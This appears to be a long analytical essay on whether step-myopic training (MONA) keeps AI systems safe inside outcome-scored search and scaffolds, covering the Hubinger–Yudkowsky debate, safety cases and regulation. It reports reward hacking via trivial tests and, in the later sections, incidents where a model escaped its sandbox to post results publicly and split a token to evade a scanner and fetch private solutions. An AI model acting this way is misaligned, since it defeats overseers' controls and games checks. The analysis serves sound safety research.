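Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wants a model with a short-sighted goal, which step-myopic training alone doesn't guarantee. The model would try only to produce the output that a trusted, far-sighted process would produce. His main example is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Running HCH directly would be far too inefficient, but a model might learn to predict its answers.

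Suppose a company asks such a model for a ten-year strategy. To predict HCH's answer, the model has to reason about the next ten years. But its only goal is to match that answer as closely as possible, and this goal doesn't depend on what happens to the company. Hubinger argues that this kind of model could do long-term work, such as running a company, without ever having a reason to deceive people.

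Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose pessimism Hubinger was answering, replied that calling the model myopic doesn't make the work myopic. His example was a design for a nanotechnology system, which has to produce coordinated effects over hours or days. He said the transistors in a computer have no model of the future either, but that doesn't make the computer's plans short-sighted. He endorsed another participant's description of the idea as a kind of conservation law, under which a plan can achieve specifically chosen distant effects only if something has reasoned about those effects.

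A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would next reply that the far-sightedness has moved into HCH, which is now the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that isn't capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was safe but agreed it was probably too weak. He proposed more powerful targets, such as asking the model for the hypothesis that best combines HCH's prior judgment with the evidence.

A commenter, also speaking for an imagined Yudkowsky, then argued that if the process would deceive people in some situations, an accurate imitation would too, and that an imitation too crude to copy the deception would probably also fail to copy the useful planning. Hubinger's answer was to imitate only processes that wouldn't deceive anyone.

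Yudkowsky himself objected that the copy would be imperfect. Even if the original person is trustworthy, he expects small errors to become deadly when imitations of that person do vast amounts of work. For example, if each imitated answer has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious error and nobody corrects the errors, a task that uses 3,000 answers has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation, but said his plan required a model that was actually trying to match the trusted process.

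It isn't clear how anyone would obtain such a model. Ngo asked why a model that learns to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the same planning. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal. He wanted to check what type of goal a model had before it became capable of deception, and then keep its goal within that type through further training. He guessed this check would be the hardest part of his plan.

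Hubinger cited a decision rule called LCDT as evidence that suitable goals exist. Under LCDT, a model assumes that its actions can't influence other agents. One critic agreed that the rule removes the incentives Hubinger worries about but expected it to make the model useless. To simulate HCH, the model has to simulate people, and the rule would force it to assume that its choices about the simulation don't affect the simulated people.

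Hubinger was describing a single model, but the conservation argument applies at least as directly to a system composed of myopic parts. If a step-myopic policy and a script produce an edit that helps twenty steps later, something supplied the foresight, whether human text, an overseer, a scorer or a search. Changing where the foresight comes from can still make a system safer. An overseer who can explain why an edit will help is a better source than a pass rate, which doesn't distinguish a repair from a cheat.

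### Goals in readable text

Some of the foresight may also move to where people can inspect it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made this optimistic case in 2023, arguing that agents built around language models are easier to inspect because the scaffold stores their goals and plans in ordinary language. In the bug-fixing script, for example, anyone can open the goal text and the notes file, read the plan, and change it before the next call.

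That is an advantage over a goal that exists only in a network's weights. But it protects people only if the text determines what the system does and means what it seems to mean.

The outcome scorer can direct the system toward something the text never mentions. The goal text may specify a working program, while the selection program keeps whatever passes the tests. A reader of the notes would find a plan to write tests and then code, which an honest attempt would also contain. To discover the problem, the reader would also have to examine the tests and the selection rule.

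The policy may also not follow the text. In Wang and colleagues' chart-writing experiment, rules to respect the limits of the data didn't reduce unsupported claims, while rules asking for a fuller analysis made such claims far more common. Someone reading those rules would have predicted the results badly.

Other information may pass between calls in a form that operators can't read. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning instead of only its saved notes. That harness also condensed long conversations, so the hidden reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that the notes left out much of what the model needed to play well.

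Finally, readable text can carry a hidden signal, as the tone of the summaries did in MONA's loan experiment. An operator could look for such signals in a scaffold by changing one fact at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality. The system's behavior should change when the written goal changes, but not when the operator changes a fact the system is supposed to ignore.

The policy's myopia still helps here, which the sceptic's argument overlooks. Outcome training rewards a policy for writing notes that later calls can use in ways the overseer doesn't see. Step-myopic training gives it no credit for that, so its notes are less likely to carry a hidden signal, as the loan experiment suggests. Outcome selection could still favor notes that happen to carry one, but the policy wouldn't get better at writing them.

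### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have put a MONA-trained policy inside an outcome-scored search. The closest evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who found that hacking returned when the approval in training came from simulated outcomes, but that experiment changed how the policy learned. In the camera gridworld, Heath varied the approval method, the horizon, the amount of data and the length of training, none of which concerns how many attempts a program compares after training.

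A direct test could use MONA's coding task and three policies: the original model, a MONA-trained version and a version trained on outcomes. Each policy would make 1,000 attempts at each of the 500 evaluation problems. An attempt takes one call to write a set of tests and another to write a program, so each policy would need a million calls. The researchers could then sample groups of N from these attempts to measure every N up to 300 without generating more text.

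They would apply several selection rules to the same attempts:

| Rule for choosing an attempt | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| At random | The policy's own exploit rate |
| Highest approval for the tests | The effect of selecting without outcomes |
| Most self-written tests passed | The effect of a simple outcome score |
| Highest total training reward | The effect of the score that taught the outcome-trained model to cheat |
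| Most held-out tests passed | The best result that selection could achieve |

The two outcome scores could give quite different results. Farquhar and colleagues' training reward subtracts 0.002 per character, which lowers the total for typical answers by 0.2 to 1.0. An honest 300-character program that passes all its tests therefore scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while a 100-character program that exploits trivial tests scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The quality score for the tests can change the total by at most 0.1, which is too little to close the gap, so selection by this reward would pick the exploit over the honest program. If the score counted only the tests passed, the two programs would tie.

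For each rule, the researchers would record how often the chosen attempt contains trivial tests, how often its program exploits them, and how often it passes the held-out tests. If the MONA-trained policy's exploit rate at N = 300 came close to the outcome-trained policy's, the sceptic would be right about this task. If it stayed far lower, that would show that step-myopic training still protects users under strong selection. The researchers would need the original model as a baseline to tell whether training made the exploit rarer or left its rate unchanged.

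A further comparison would test whether training made the two steps work together. The researchers would take the tests each policy selected and have a frozen copy of the original model write the programs. If the exploit remained just as common, selection would be relying on habits the original model already had. If it became much rarer only for the outcome-trained policy, training would have taught that policy to write programs that exploit the tests it selects.

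The instruction to act as a bad programmer complicates the experiment because it may make trivial tests more common in the original model. Farquhar and colleagues say that without the instruction, ordinary training still teaches the hack, but the MONA model learns nothing new because Gemini already solves these problems well. The experiment should therefore include harder problems on which MONA training improves the model without that instruction.

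The camera gridworld would be a much easier place to start, because the code is public and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Most of the original agents would be unsuitable, since they always choose the same best action and 300 attempts would be identical, but the neural-network version keeps some randomness. In the released data that Heath examined, MONA with ideal approval has a hacking rate of 0.0%, but a true rate of 0.04% would round to the same figure. At that rate, best-of-300 would return the hack about 11% of the time, because pushing in both boxes earns nearly twice as much as pushing in one and an outcome scorer would choose the hack whenever it appeared.

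## What a safety argument has to cover

Developers and their customers already run policies inside search programs and scaffolds, but nobody has measured how much protection step-myopic training would give there. A safety argument for such a system therefore has to rest on other evidence. Engineers in safety-critical industries present this kind of argument as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

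A safety argument has to start from a limit on risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example one harmful result in 10,000 tasks. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but also lists open questions about how to write and use them.

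### Weights and composed systems

MONA's guarantee about training holds wherever the weights run, but it doesn't cover most of what determines how often a deployed system causes harm. In the trivial-tests example, a developer could publish an accurate 1% exploit rate for single attempts and still mislead a customer who compares 100 attempts per run and gets the exploit in 63% of runs.

A safety claim about a composed system has to name the system's components and setting, and it stops applying when any of them changes. If the company with the bug-fixing script raises N from 100 to 300 or adds a new test suite, it has a new system, even though the model's weights are the same. Most software companies would treat either change as routine and wouldn't ask a safety team to review it.

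### A claim for each component

A safety case for the bug-fixing script would need at least the following claims.

| Component | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A single attempt rarely causes the harm, and training gave no step credit for later results | Counts from many single attempts, plus the training code and reward records |
| Scorer | Harmful work doesn't get higher scores than honest work, even among the top scores | Independent checks of the winning outputs at the full N, and the origin of the scorer's labels |
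| Search budget | The program compares at most N attempts, or K candidates per step, including retries | Limits in the code and logs of actual runs |
| Goal text and memory | Stored text doesn't make harm more likely from one attempt to the next | Failure rates on early and late attempts, and tests that change one stored fact at a time |
| Tools | No combination of permitted calls can reach systems outside the task | A list of permissions, and long attempts by strong models to break out |
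| Stopping rule | The run ends after a fixed number of attempts, even if none passes | Trials on tasks that have no honest solution |
| Later training | Nobody trains the policy on selected attempts without writing a new safety case | Records of where all training data came from |

Developers can test a system's success check before release by giving the system impossible tasks, which takes little effort. A system that works correctly reports failure after its last permitted attempt. If it reports success, the check has a flaw.

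Tests of the tools have to last as long as real runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that developed a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the result publicly. Earlier models had given up, and a half-hour test of the same sandbox would probably have missed the vulnerability.

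Records of later training matter because a policy stops being step-myopic once it learns from attempts that passed. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, says OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, including data generation and grading. The same records would show whether the coding model's successful attempts had entered its training data.

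The argument as a whole is less certain than any single claim in the table, because all seven claims have to hold. If reviewers are 95% sure of each claim and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 70% sure that all seven are true.

Backup protections have the opposite effect, because harm can then occur only if they all fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection. The company cites its July incident, in which agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone. If four layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past them all. If the layers tend to miss the same actions, as many as one in ten could get through.

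### The step-trained coder with 1,000 attempts

Suppose the company sets N at 1,000 and tolerates one harmful result in 10,000 tasks. Harm here means that the returned program sends passwords to an outside server, through several edits that each look innocent. Since selection can multiply the probability of any result by at most N, the system stays within the limit if a single attempt causes this harm with probability

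$$p \le \frac{1/10{,}000}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The company can test this by running *n* attempts and finding no failures. If the true rate were *p*, that would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p} = 30 \text{ million}$$

At 28 steps each, the test's 30 million attempts take 840 million calls to the policy. If one failure appears, the company needs about 47 million attempts in total to support the same claim. If its inspectors recognize only half of the harmful attempts, it needs 60 million attempts with no detected failure. The attempts must also cover the range of tasks that the system will face, since 30 million attempts at the same 100 bugs would provide little evidence about other bugs.

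The company could test the composed system instead. Showing a risk below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, and each run contains 1,000 attempts, so the total is again 30 million attempts. Inspectors would examine only the 30,000 returned programs, but the result would apply only to the scorer used in the test. A limit of 1 in 10 million per attempt holds for every scorer, including a test suite that a customer writes later.

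Both calculations assume that only the returned program can do harm. If the attempts run with live network access, a discarded one can also leak passwords. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts does is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The upper limit for selection is then the actual risk, and a better scorer can't reduce it.

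Memory can also invalidate the calculation. Suppose error messages from failed attempts make the policy more likely to try to access the network, so that *p* rises steadily from 1 in 10 million on the first attempt to 1 in 100,000 on the last. The limit is then the sum of the thousand separate probabilities, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the tolerated risk. A test that used only first attempts would miss the increase.

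An independent check makes the testing more practical. If a scanner catches 99% of harmful attempts before selection, the tolerated rate per attempt rises to 1 in 100,000, and the company needs only 300,000 attempts without a failure. Showing that the scanner catches 99% takes about 300 planted examples with no misses. The weak point is that the planted examples may not resemble what the policy would write. If the scanner misses half of the policy's own harmful attempts, it only halves the risk.

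Step-myopic training may help keep *p* low, but it provides none of these figures, and only testing can show whether *p* is low enough. The trivial-tests exploit appears in 1% of attempts, which is too often to pass the calculation.

### Four candidates at each of 50 steps

Suppose the company replaces best-of-1,000 with a program that generates four candidates at each of 50 steps and keeps the highest-scoring one. This program takes much less compute because it generates 200 steps per task instead of 50,000. But each choice can make a step up to four times as likely, so a whole trajectory can become up to 4^50, or about 1.3 × 10^30, times as likely. To keep the system's risk below 1 in 10,000 using this limit alone, the risk per trajectory before selection would have to be below about 8 × 10^−35. No test can show that the risk is that low, so the safety argument has to rest on the scorer.

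A safety argument could claim that selection makes each step of a harmful trajectory at most *f* times as likely as it is under the policy alone. A 50-step harmful trajectory then becomes at most f^50 times as likely. The table shows how many failure-free attempts by the policy alone the company would need at 95% confidence.

| Largest increase per step, *f* | Largest increase over 50 steps | Attempts needed |
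|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 1 | 30,000 |
| 1.05 | 11 | 340,000 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 3.5 million |
| 1.2 | 9,100 | 270 million |
| 4 (any scorer) | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^34 |

A small preference at each step is therefore enough to invalidate the argument. In the earlier example of an overseer who ignored test coverage, selection raised the share of trivial tests from 5% to about 9.5%, a factor of 1.9 in a single step. Small preferences are also hard to measure. Reliably distinguishing a frequency of 5.5% from one of 5% takes about 31,000 samples with selection and as many without it, for only one kind of step in one situation. Nobody can measure the factor for harmful steps they haven't thought of.

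The company could also restrict the steps at which the program may choose. If the program compares four candidates at only five of the 50 steps and accepts the first candidate at the rest, the limit is 4^5 = 1,024. That brings the company back to about 30 million attempts, and an auditor can verify the restriction by reading the code.

### Tests of safety inside scaffolds

Most published safety benchmarks test a model without any scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much scaffolds change the results by giving the same questions to six models in four configurations. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). The main experiment produced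 62,808 scored answers.

| Configuration | How it works | Change in safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | Baseline |
| ReAct | The model reasons in a loop of up to five rounds | −0.7 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy criticizes the answer, with up to two revisions | −0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the parts and combines the results | −7.3 points |

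The map-reduce result is one extra failure for every 14 questions. But most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the model usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. According to Gringras's summary of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the options reached at most 4% of the calls that worked on the parts. When Gringras changed the scaffold to pass the options along, 40–89% of the loss disappeared.

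The answer format mattered more than the scaffolds did. In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% safe | 53.3% safe |
| BBQ (social bias) | 83.0% safe | 99.2% safe |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% safe | 85.0% safe |
| MMLU (general knowledge, for comparison) | 85.4% correct | 76.2% correct |

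The fall on MMLU makes it unlikely that the scoring of open-ended answers was simply more lenient. Gringras concludes that the map-reduce result reflects a mismatch between test and deployment, not a failure of alignment. That conclusion is too strong, because the study's own breakdown attributes 11–60% of the loss to real changes in behavior.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama. A developer therefore can't apply evidence about a scaffold from one model to another. Gringras built the test software with Opus, one of the tested models, but reports that the conclusions hold when Opus is left out.

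These results don't extend to long plans. None of the scaffolds had external tools, and each score measured a single answer, so no early step could become useful many steps later. The models also ran without randomness where their settings allowed it, which leaves a selection program almost no variation to select from. Even if all 62,808 answers had been safe, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 21,000, while the step-trained coder needs a rate of 1 in 10 million.

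### Acceptable steps and safe models

Benchmarks of single answers miss a problem that occurred with OpenAI's long-running model. While working on a task, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve.

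After pausing access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can stop a session. OpenAI also recommends evaluations that match the length of real tasks. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. OpenAI published no catch rate, so a safety case couldn't use this result to support a figure such as 99%.

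A monitor that reads one trajectory can still miss a plan spread across several models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how an attacker can divide a harmful task, giving the difficult but innocent parts to a capable, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. Such combinations produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

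Step-myopic training offers little protection when an attacker combines a capable model with a weak, unrestricted one. An overseer would rightly approve every step the capable model takes, because the harmful purpose exists only in the attacker's scaffold and the other model's output. Jones and colleagues conclude that testers should look for misuse of combinations as well as of single models. A developer can't test every combination, but can at least test the policy paired with a weak, unrestricted model.

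Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) takes up the same problem for large groups of agents. It considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of cooperating agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Its proposals therefore cover the markets and other settings where agents interact, as well as the safety of each agent.

### What rules and developers now require

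The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) has a safety and security chapter for providers of models with systemic risk. The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories accept that their risk assessments should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available at inference. A provider of the coding model would therefore have reason to consider best-of-N, which customers can set up with a few lines of code.

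An appendix on testing requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods for bringing out a model's abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The methods must match the model's expected use and the means of people who might misuse it. Examples include adjusting inference compute, scaffolding and tools.

The appendix therefore calls for testing more than the model alone, but companies can put much less effort into these tests than users put into their own attempts. The Future of Life Institute found reports of pass@5 results, which count a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A behavior with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt appears at least once in about 5% of groups of five attempts, compared with 95% of groups of 300.

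Signing the code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers can show compliance with the law in other ways and that the European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Commission also acknowledges in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that scaffolding can make a model a systemic risk even if it is less advanced than the leading models.

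OpenAI's rules have moved toward covering the whole system. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a system that reaches High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It lists long-range autonomy only as a research category, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and evaluations. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and EU law, covers externally deployed models and some internal deployments, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

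In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures, such as penalizing models that exploit their training environments and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run.

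These guidelines cover reinforcement learning only, not internal or external deployment. For the step-trained coder, they would help establish what training rewarded and where the training data came from. They wouldn't limit how many attempts a customer compares or affect which attempts the customer's scorer rates highly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the method of listing known risks, and the table of seven claims above has the same weakness.

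By November, OpenAI said it had introduced a safety case process and that it evaluates both models and safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review decides whether a model advances to the next stage. OpenAI expects alignment and system-level controls to matter more as a model gains broader access, which is also when customers begin to put it into their own scaffolds.

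### When a customer adds the scaffold

Neither the provider of a policy nor the customer who builds a scaffold around it can write the whole safety case alone. The provider knows how the policy was trained and can run millions of attempts, while the customer knows the scorer, the tools, the stopping rule and the number of attempts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* assigns the task to developers and excludes companies that build products on their models. The EU code's safety chapter similarly addresses model providers, and covers a customer's scaffold only as far as the provider could reasonably foresee it.

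When different parties each select from several attempts, the total number of attempts can multiply without anyone noticing. Suppose the provider generates ten attempts for every request and returns the best. A software company calls this service 100 times and keeps the best result, and its user asks for five versions and picks one. The final program is then chosen from 5,000 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of harm, the user's risk is at most 1 in 2,000. That limit is five times the 1 in 10,000 that the software company tolerated, even though each party could have stayed within a budget of 1,000 attempts.

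There is a good argument for making the provider responsible for all of this, because one large test by the provider would serve thousands of customers, few of whom could afford 30 million attempts. But a provider can't test a scorer that doesn't exist yet, and customers who bear no responsibility have little reason to limit their own searches.

A more workable division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The provider would publish the failure rate per attempt, the tasks and tools it tested, and the largest number of attempts its evidence covers, including any selection the provider does itself. A customer who stays within those limits could rely on the provider's evidence and would only have to justify the scorer and the tools. A customer who exceeds them, adds step-by-step selection, or trains on the results would need a new safety case.

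Providers that serve the model online can enforce part of this by limiting the number of calls. But unless customers label their calls, providers usually can't tell whether 1,000 of them are attempts at the same task or at 1,000 different ones. If a provider releases the weights, it can't count the attempts or stop anyone from training on the winning attempts.
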